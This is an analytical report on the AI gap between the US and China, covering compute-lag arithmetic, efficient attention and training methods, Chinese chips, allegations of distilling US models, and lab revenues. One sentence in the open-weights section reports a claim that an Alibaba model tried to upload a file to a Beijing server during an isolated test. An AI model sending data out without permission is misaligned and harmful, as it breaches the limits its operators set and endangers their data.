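Suppose that a model's capability depends on its effective compute, meaning the number of training operations multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses them. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and the follower always has 1/D as much as the leader. The follower is then where the leader was L years ago, with

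g^L = D, and therefore L = log(D) / log(g)

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were also cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. A follower with a tenth as much effective compute would be log(10)/log(12) = 0.93 years behind, or 11 months.

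The lag stays the same as long as the compute deficit and the growth rate do. A steady lag therefore doesn't prove that Chinese companies are copying US ones. Two companies that never saw each other's work would also have a steady lag between them if one had a tenth of the other's compute and both improved at the same rate.

The logarithm also makes the lag surprisingly insensitive to the number of chips, since each doubling of the deficit adds only 3.3 months. Export controls that halved China's compute would make it spend a great deal of money and effort, but they would lengthen the lag by less than the difference between some of the estimates for a single model.

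| Measure of the deficit | Deficit | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against Qwen3-Max | 4.4 times | 7 months |
| US against Chinese share of chips since 2022 | 7 times | 9 to 10 months |
| GPT-5 against Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 times | 13 months |
| Grok 4 against Kimi K2 Thinking | 119 times | 23 months |

The growth rate is uncertain too. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the leader's compute grew at that rate, effective compute would rise by a factor of about 7.5 a year, and a tenfold deficit would mean a lag of 14 months instead of 11.

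Most of these predicted lags are longer than the one testers observe. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about as high as OpenAI's o4-mini, released almost seven months earlier. Under the formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a fourfold deficit in compute, but K2 Thinking seems to have used a sixteenth as much compute as GPT-5. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, Moonshot got about four times as much out of each operation as the formula assumes.

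More efficient Chinese methods could explain that, but so could the advantages of following, such as knowing what already works and training on the leader's outputs. All of these count as efficiency in the formula, so its results don't distinguish between them.

Comparing models with similar compute doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August, took almost the same amount of compute. Qwen scored 145 and gpt-oss 140. But OpenAI designed gpt-oss to fit on one chip, with only 5 billion active parameters compared with Qwen's 22 billion, and it had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

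### What the formula leaves out

A company needs chips for much more than one big training run. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve about a billion users. Experiments can use more compute than final training runs, and Epoch AI found that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

A Chinese company with few chips can concentrate them on one large run and produce a good model, but it will have tested fewer ideas beforehand. For a while it can borrow ideas from others. If US companies publish less, or if the next advance takes thousands of expensive experiments to find, the same shortage of chips will delay it longer than the formula predicts.

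A company short of chips also has to divide them between research and serving users. Reasoning models and agents make this harder because they write far more text for each task.

Chip counts also leave out quality and location. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they undervalue the H20, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than the H100 for serving users. A smuggled chip may be hard to repair because Nvidia won't service it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. A reader replied that the delay shouldn't hinder training much, and that China's limits on exporting user data were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about training, since most data transfer during a run happens within the data centre.

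The effects of export controls take years to appear. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could legally buy before October 2023, so V3 shows little about what a company could do under the stricter rules that followed.

### Cheaper attention

Chinese developers have put much of their effort into attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. As a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. In a long document, this stored data can fill a chip's memory and limit how many users the chip can serve at once.

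DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model uses to store information about earlier tokens. The model stores one short, compressed list of numbers for each token in each layer and uses it to reconstruct the keys and values that attention needs. In V3, each list has 576 numbers, compared with 32,768 for standard attention with the same dimensions. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V2 needed 93% less of this memory than the company's previous large model and could produce text up to 5.8 times as fast, though the two models also differed in other ways.

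US developers already had a method that saves less memory than DeepSeek's, in which groups of attention heads (units that each track a different kind of connection) share their keys and values. DeepSeek's engineers later made a fairer comparison, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses this older method. The largest Llama 3.1 model needs 516 kilobytes per token, and DeepSeek's V3 needs 70, about a seventh as much. Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's method for Kimi K2, as did Z.ai for GLM-5 and the French company Mistral for Mistral Large 3. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 4 kept the older method.

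Compression reduces the memory but not the number of comparisons between tokens, which grows with the square of a text's length. In September 2025, DeepSeek reduced the comparisons with sparse attention. A lightweight component first scans the earlier text and selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens, and the full attention mechanism then processes only those. In a text of 128,000 tokens, it makes about 60 times fewer comparisons. The total saving is smaller because the scan still covers all the earlier text and the rest of the model needs as much computation as before. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the method and reported almost no loss in quality. Z.ai then used the method in GLM-5.

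Moonshot went further with Kimi Linear, an experimental model from October 2025. Three out of four layers keep a summary of fixed size and update it as the model reads, instead of storing a list for each token. These layers therefore do the same amount of work for each new token, however long the text gets. Every fourth layer uses DeepSeek's compressed attention, because a fixed-size summary loses some details. Moonshot reported up to 75% less memory and up to six times the writing speed on texts of a million tokens.

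Alibaba had released a similar hybrid a month earlier, and the US developers Nvidia and Ai2 have related designs. Chinese companies with similar chip shortages have reached different conclusions about whether hybrids are the best choice. MiniMax used one in January 2025 but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October, because its engineers had found weaknesses in complex reasoning.

### Cheaper training

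Mixture of experts saves calculation in both training and use. Google researchers applied the idea to language models in 2017, and Mistral's Mixtral model from 2023 had eight experts in each layer, two of them active for each token. DeepSeek divided the experts into many smaller ones. Its V3 model has 256 per layer and picks eight for each token, plus one that is always active. This raises the number of possible combinations in a layer from Mixtral's 28 to about 400 trillion, so the model can match its specialised knowledge to a piece of text much more closely.

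V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so training takes only about 250 billion operations per token. The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and needs nearly ten times as many operations. Moonshot's models use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token than V3 does, about 3% in Kimi K2 and less than 2% in K3. US companies also build these mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts per layer and uses four for each token, and Meta switched to the design for Llama 4.

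DeepSeek designed part of V3 around the export controls. The model's experts are spread over many chips that must constantly exchange data, and Nvidia had slowed that exchange in the H800. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. It would have had less need for either measure with unrestricted H100s.

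DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This can double the speed of the main calculations and halve the memory they need, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. To limit these errors, DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In its tests, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. Inflection, a US startup, had already announced a large model trained partly in 8 bits in 2023, and Meta later used 8-bit training for its largest Llama 4 model.

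The savings in V3 lowered its training cost. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million, while Meta reported 31 million for the largest Llama 3.1. But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies claim that DeepSeek used the outputs of US models, and that this let it understate the cost.

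Moonshot contributed to training mainly by improving the optimiser, the procedure that determines how each parameter changes after the model makes an error. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts every parameter separately. A newer one, Muon, adjusts a whole table of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Keller Jordan, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, developed Muon with colleagues in 2024. Moonshot adapted it to larger models and reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same result.

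For Kimi K2, Moonshot added a safeguard that limits attention scores when they grow too large. It then trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the error. Such jumps can force a company to repeat days of work. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5. Outside tests have found smaller savings, however. In 2025, researchers at Stanford carefully tuned both kinds of optimiser and found that methods like Muon were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on very small models but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Those models are much smaller than K2, so the saving at full size remains uncertain.

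### Training on Chinese chips

Switching to Chinese chips frees a developer from US export rules, though it doesn't reduce the compute a model needs. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to power training. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

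Training a model is harder than serving it because thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation for weeks, and one faulty chip can hold up the rest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points to high defect rates and a chip supply scattered among many developers as obstacles. Huawei showed in 2025 that large runs were possible when it trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, using 30% of their theoretical speed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

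The arithmetic doesn't rule out Meituan's claim. Suppose each accelerator was only as powerful as Huawei's older Ascend 910B, which ChinaTalk counts as a third of an H100. Running at 30% of their theoretical speed, 50,000 of them could perform all the operations in DeepSeek-V3's training in about eight days. The run would still be practical if faults and idle time made it several times longer.

Chinese chips could also support much larger runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. If all of them worked together at 30% of their theoretical speed, they could match Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5 in about a month. Matching Grok 4 would take eight months. But the data centre has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest, and a company that used every chip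 for a month-long run would have none there for other work during that time.

China's main problem is that it has too few AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It says that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, holds back production, and that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. Chinese models trail by months rather than years partly because their makers can still use older, rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, and can combine many weaker chips to do the work of a few strong ones.

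### Is efficiency a Chinese style?

Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group whom Osmonbekov interviewed, argues that a lack of compute led Chinese labs to make attention roughly ten times more efficient, while US labs at first threw more compute "at an inefficient technique". Bloomberg Intelligence's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* similarly contrasts the heavy use of Nvidia chips in the US with a leaner Chinese approach that may give up some performance.

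The published designs support part of this argument. DeepSeek's compressed attention and its selection of 2,048 tokens were new, and other companies adopted them. This counts against the strict lag view that the main ideas appear in US models first. V3's way of routing data around the H800's slow connections also shows that a shortage can shape the details of a model's design.

But we know much more about Chinese methods because Chinese companies publish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about their best models, so outsiders can't compare their attention methods with DeepSeek's. These companies also have good reason to save compute, since a small saving on each request adds up to a lot of money with a billion users. Google offered a model that could read a million tokens in February 2024, before DeepSeek released V2, and must have found some way to make that affordable. The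 few designs that US companies publish use many of the same methods. In gpt-oss, half the layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, and OpenAI published the weights in a format that uses about four bits per parameter.

Chinese flagship models have also grown, from 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V3 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. The number used for each token rose much less, from 37 billion to about 50 billion, so this growth is compatible with saving computation but not with saving memory. Even at four bits each, K3's parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H100s can hold. Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, so a design that saves computation by storing more parameters suits restricted Nvidia chips better than Chinese ones.

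Chinese companies also use more compute when they can get it. Moonshot says the engineering behind K3.1 Pro's post-training is a way to get predictable gains from added compute, which is much the same as OpenAI's strategy.

An efficient design also doesn't guarantee that a model is cheap to use. The price of a task depends on the number of tokens as well as the price of each one, so a model whose attention mechanism needs little compute can still be expensive if it generates many tokens. Burke calls US models "token hogs", but Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro also used a lot of tokens. It generated 150 million to complete the tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. It cost $2.11 per task and ranked 85th out of 113 models on cost.

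Other Chinese models seem to be good value. Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of a company that measures businesses' use of AI, told Osmonbekov that GLM-5.2 and two Kimi models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US models. We can infer little about the models' designs from this, because prices also reflect profit margins and a cheaper US model might also handle those tasks reasonably well.

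On this evidence, the shortage has changed what Chinese engineers work on more than what kind of model they build. They have put unusual effort into memory and communication between chips, and have made advances there. But their models are still mixture-of-experts transformers with long post-training, and companies in both countries now choose from mostly the same methods. The shortage probably explains the lag better than it explains any difference in kind, although Chinese companies have kept the lag shorter than their chip supply alone would suggest.

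## How much of the catching up comes from training on US models' outputs?

Chinese models do better than you would expect from China's chip supply, and many US officials and AI companies attribute this to distillation, which here means training on the outputs of US models. There is good evidence that Chinese companies do this on a large scale. How much it helps is far less certain, because nobody outside the companies can compare a model trained on these outputs with the same model trained without them.

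### What a stronger model can teach a weaker one

In the original form of distillation, the developer has the weights of both models. The stronger model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the developer adjusts the weaker model until its probabilities are similar. For each word of a text, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

Here q(w) is the stronger model's probability for the word w, p(w) is the weaker model's, and the sum runs over all possible words. The loss is smallest when p(w) equals q(w) for every word.

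A company that can only send prompts to a rival's model sees the words it produces but not their probabilities. If the model would write "large" 60% of the time, "big" 30% and "huge" 10%, someone with the weights can get all three numbers at once, while an outsider needs many answers to estimate them. Training on the words alone teaches roughly the same thing but takes more text. scaling01 notes that distillation technically requires access to the model itself, but the political dispute is about training on its text alone.

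*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how a company can use a stronger model's text output to train its own model. The company can collect the stronger model's answers and train its own model to imitate them. Answers that include the reasoning steps are more useful because they show how to reach a solution, which is why many US companies hide their models' reasoning. The company can also ask the stronger model to write practice tasks or clean errors out of training data. The stronger model runs on US chips, which leaves the company's own chips free for other work.

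The stronger model can also act as a grader. The weaker model attempts a problem many times, the stronger one scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A capable model is needed to grade work that a simple program can't check, such as whether a large piece of software still works properly after translation into another programming language. Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so a model trained this way can end up better than its grader, which rarely happens when a model only imitates a stronger one.

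In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek measured how much a small model gains from imitation. Its researchers trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. One learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The other learned to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by R1. It was cheaper to train and solved 73%, compared with 80% for R1 itself. But the researchers had R1's full reasoning, which outsiders usually can't get from US models.

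A model trained on another model's outputs is poor at picking up skills that the examples don't cover. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters thought the answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but factual tests showed the models had mostly picked up its style. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples. A company that wants to distil a frontier model therefore still needs a strong base model of its own, along with the chips and engineers to build it. The outputs also don't reveal the frontier model's internal design.

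### The allegations of 2026

On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and gave figures for each. Anthropic made larger claims in a June letter to US senators, which Constantin describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). It did so again in September, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

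The US government made the broadest accusation on September 8, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. At the end of the month, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning (Johnson, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026).

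| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges from April to June | Constantin |
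| September | US government | Six companies | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| September | Anthropic | Seven companies, including Xiaomi | 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation | ClawBeat |
| September | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot, among others | 16,000 prompts in two days of July | Johnson |

Anthropic's February accusations are the best supported. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no evidence for linking its case to Moonshot.

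The government's account has some odd details. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have merged several episodes into one. Their list doesn't include o1, the OpenAI model whose reasoning ability R1 matched. For Moonshot, they list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

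The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot launched K3. That left time to add examples in post-training, but not to shape K3's design or most of its first stage of training. OpenAI's case can explain little or nothing about K3, because the activity peaked on July 24 and 25, after K3's launch.

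The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their value. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. Epoch AI estimates that R1's entire set of examples for imitation had 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even a third of the exchanges would contain far more tokens than R1's set, but the three companies did not take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, or roughly 1.4 to 3.7 billion tokens at Lambert's rate. Moonshot's share would be 30 to 80 billion, enough to matter a great deal in post-training but tiny compared with the 15.5 trillion tokens in Kimi K2's first stage of training.

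### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common practice and said US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Osmonbekov reported that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "self-reliance". In an interview for Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

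The ministry is right that the technique is normal. Anthropic itself says leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the US complaint is about permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, whereas Chinese companies publish their weights for others to use, so US companies' use of Chinese models isn't a close parallel.

Moonshot's defence is more relevant to how K3 became so good. According to 佘, the company said that K3's improvement came mainly from original design work. 佘 lists its optimiser, its attention that needs less compute and its arrangement of experts, and adds that Moonshot plainly didn't distil these. That last point is convincing, because a model's answers don't reveal its internal design. But a company can design its own model and still train it on another model's answers. The design affects how much a model learns from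 a given amount of compute, and the post-training examples affect which skills it learns.

Some people in China take the problem seriously. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS adds that companies in such a competitive market would be making a serious strategic error if they spent this much effort on distillation and it didn't work. This is a good argument that distillation helps, but not that it is the core of their progress.

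### Does copying explain the progress?

None of the accusers has estimated the benefit of distillation. The September disclosures don't measure its role in China's AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

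Kimi K2 Thinking was about six months closer to the frontier than the compute formula implied. Those six months would reflect the combined effect of distillation, published research, Moonshot's own ideas and every other advantage. But distillation alone could have narrowed the gap by more than six months if Moonshot was weaker than US companies in other ways, and the formula and the compute estimates behind it could be badly wrong.

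The companies that copied most, according to Anthropic's reports, don't have the best models, which suggests that copying isn't the main cause of progress. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot in the February report, and Alibaba had by far the most in the later ones, yet Moonshot has had the strongest Chinese models for much of 2026. Anthropic can count only the copying it detected, and only from its own models, so the ranking could be misleading. Still, how a company uses the data seems to matter at least as much as how much it collects.

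The timing doesn't fit the distillation explanation well either. US agencies say that several Chinese companies were distilling US models in the second half of 2025, when the leading Chinese scores on Epoch AI's scale hardly moved. On the Artificial Analysis index, though, scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than US ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation could be the reason, but scaling01 also suggests that catching up is easier than leading, that companies can train for the skills on that index, and that the fastest-growing Chinese companies may have been lucky. scaling01 doubts that the date of the acceleration is good evidence of when large-scale distillation began.

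The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* looks for signs of copying in K3's weaknesses. Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see few examples of hacking. This could plausibly explain why K3 did much worse at hacking than the best US models, but compared with US models from early 2026, its lag in hacking was no longer than its overall lag. K3's worst subject was research mathematics, which US companies have no such reason to block.

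CNAS finds it equally hard to explain why Chinese models come closer to US ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Science and programming skills may be easier to distil from US models, or Chinese companies may spend their limited resources on skills that customers will pay for.

The best test so far is Kimi K3.1 Pro. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that abilities gained through distillation might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the July campaign by July 28, and other US defences also became stricter. Chinese flagships were then scarce for about two months, as one would expect if their makers depended on US outputs. But K3.1 Pro, released that October, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, up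 from 44 for K3, as Willison reported.

As 佘 argues, this counts against the strongest form of the distillation claim, which is that progress stops once US companies cut off access. But it doesn't show that Moonshot managed without US outputs. Data collected before the defences tightened would still have been useful afterwards, and K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, the stage in which such data helps most. It also isn't known how well the new defences worked.

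K3.1 Pro also scored higher than Fable 5, the model that Moonshot had supposedly copied, and slightly higher than Fable 5.1. Simple imitation is unlikely to produce that result, so Moonshot must have added something, such as extensive trial-and-error training of its own, perhaps with US models as graders. K3.1 Pro did much worse on the next, harder version of the index, so its lead over those models may have been limited to familiar kinds of task.

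### Other ways that ideas spread

A company can learn from US research without access to Claude or GPT. Google published the transformer in 2017, and the cheaper attention methods that Osmonbekov describes build on that paper. Chinese companies also learn from each other's published methods and weights. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled a US model, others can distil the result. Some copying is unplanned, because the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the web pages in their training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

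Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Meta. Some of this transfer is illegal. Axios notes that in 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But experience in the US isn't essential. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

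Developers in both countries also use much of the same software. PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building models, began at Meta, and vLLM, a popular program for serving them, began at Berkeley. Both are free, so a Chinese startup doesn't have to write its own. But these tools save everyone time, so they help a new company get started more than they help it catch up with OpenAI.

Knowing that something works may help followers more than any of these. OpenAI's o1 showed that a model's answers improved with more reward-based training and more time to think, so other companies knew where to direct their compute. If a leader has to test ten expensive ideas to find one that works, a follower that knows which one worked can skip the other nine, even if it has to work out all the details itself. US companies can hide their models' reasoning and restrict access, but they can't sell a product without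 revealing what it can do.

These channels are hard to separate because a company can use all of them on one model. For R1, the published method and the proof that reasoning models worked probably mattered more than Claude's outputs, since DeepSeek's reported exchanges with Claude were few. Distillation was probably more important for the coding agents of 2026, because US companies keep their practice tasks and training data private and, as CNAS notes, China's industry for supplying such material is less developed. Distillation has probably shortened the Chinese lag, perhaps by months, but there isn't enough evidence for a more exact figure.

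### What distillation means for the two views

Distillation makes models more alike, which favours the view that Chinese models trail US models rather than differ from them in kind. A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers will tend to share some of Claude's skills, phrases and mistakes, and it can't learn from a new Claude model until that model exists. Similar answers from Chinese and US models are therefore weak evidence that their makers reached the same methods independently.

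But a model trained on US models' outputs may differ from every one of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies try to copy the best abilities of each US model. A model trained on several others' outputs could end up with a mixture of strengths that none of them has, as K3 did. Companies also choose what not to copy. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. The divergence view can therefore be right about how a model behaves even if many of the model's skills came from US models.

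Distillation alone doesn't put a follower ahead, because the follower still depends on others to make the next advance. It can help a company that also does original research. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that distilled abilities give a developer a better starting point for its next models, especially as AI takes over more of the research. To pass US models, the company would still need ideas that US companies hadn't already tried and enough compute to run its own experiments.

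## Do different incentives lead Chinese companies to build different models?

Chinese AI companies earn far less than their US competitors, and some potential customers abroad don't trust a service run from China. Publishing a model's weights helps win those customers and attract investors, which largely explains why the best open-weight models now come from China. These pressures have changed the models themselves much less, because companies in both countries want many of the same customers.

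### Where the money comes from

China's best-known AI startups mostly sell access to their models. Developers pay per token to use a model from their own software through an API, and some companies also sell subscriptions. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), a report on Moonshot's plan to list on the stock market, gives revenue figures for several of these startups. The DeepSeek rate below comes from 孔's *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (2026), a profile of DeepSeek's founder, and the Anthropic rate comes from Cloutier and colleagues.

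| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | About $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion in August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | Over $800 million in August |
| DeepSeek | About $70 million, January to July | $1 billion by October |
| Moonshot | Not published | Over $300 million in June |
| Anthropic | Not given | Over $65 billion in August |

The four Chinese rates add up to less than $4 billion, about 6% of Anthropic's. Even that may be too high. "Annualised revenue" can mean a year of subscription income or the latest sales scaled up to a year, and 晚点LatePost notes that Z.ai and MiniMax haven't said clearly which they use. Z.ai's August rate implies sales of about $133 million a month, more than five times its monthly average for the first half of the year. Demand grew very fast that summer, but one-off projects could also have raised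 the figure.

Alibaba gets most of its AI revenue from its cloud business, which rents out computers and software. According to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, the cloud business's AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) from July to September, partly from AI labs that train and run models there. Alibaba's own model lab and its Qwen apps had revenue of only 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion, more than the whole cloud business made in profit. Every extra user of the standalone app adds to the computing bill, so popularity alone doesn't reduce the losses.

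Alibaba also spent 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) on data centres and other equipment in those three months. At the average rate of its last two quarters, it would spend about $35 billion a year. That is roughly a fifth of the average for the four US companies that planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changing rules on access to computing power might force the company to lower its long-term targets.

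The startups depend on investors to pay for their next models. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, then raised about 50 billion yuan by June, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. It raised almost $16 billion in a second round in October. Z.ai and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot hopes to raise $3 billion there, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

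### What the Chinese government asks for

In August 2025, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus". The council asked ministries and local governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services, welfare and public administration. It wants AI agents and smart devices to have a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but the plan doesn't define the rate precisely.

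The plan encourages open-source development and rewards wide use, which favours models that are cheap and easy to adapt. But it doesn't require companies to publish their best models. A factory can use a closed model through Alibaba's cloud and still count towards the target. The US government's AI Action Plan, published a month earlier, also encourages open-weight models, so government encouragement can't explain much of the difference between the countries.

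The Chinese state also has influence as an investor. A national AI fund took part in DeepSeek's first funding round, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the second. But Liang invested a large sum himself to stay in control, and there is no sign so far that these shareholders have changed what DeepSeek builds.

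### Why give a model away?

A US bank may be unwilling to send its documents to a server in Beijing. If the weights are public, the bank can run the model on its own machines or pay a US hosting company to do so, and the documents never reach the developer. This also saves the developer's scarce chips, because the model runs on someone else's computers. After launching K3, Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power.

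Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove every doubt about it. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere, which sells competing models, said that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Still, customers who run a model privately can block such a connection, unlike customers of a Chinese-hosted service.

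The drawback of releasing an open model is that the company hosting it collects the fee. Fireworks, a US company that serves open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

Moonshot has therefore tightened its terms. According to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under Moonshot AI's stricter K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. Companies that use K3 only internally don't need one. By September, Moonshot was negotiating a share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. K3 is still open to most users, but Moonshot now treats it partly as a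 product to license.

### What the ATOM study measured

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 open-weight language models released since ChatGPT and assigned each to the US, China or Europe by its developer's headquarters. To compare quality, they took the best open model from each region on Arena and on the Artificial Analysis index. To compare use, they counted:

- downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models
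- new models that other people made by adapting an existing one
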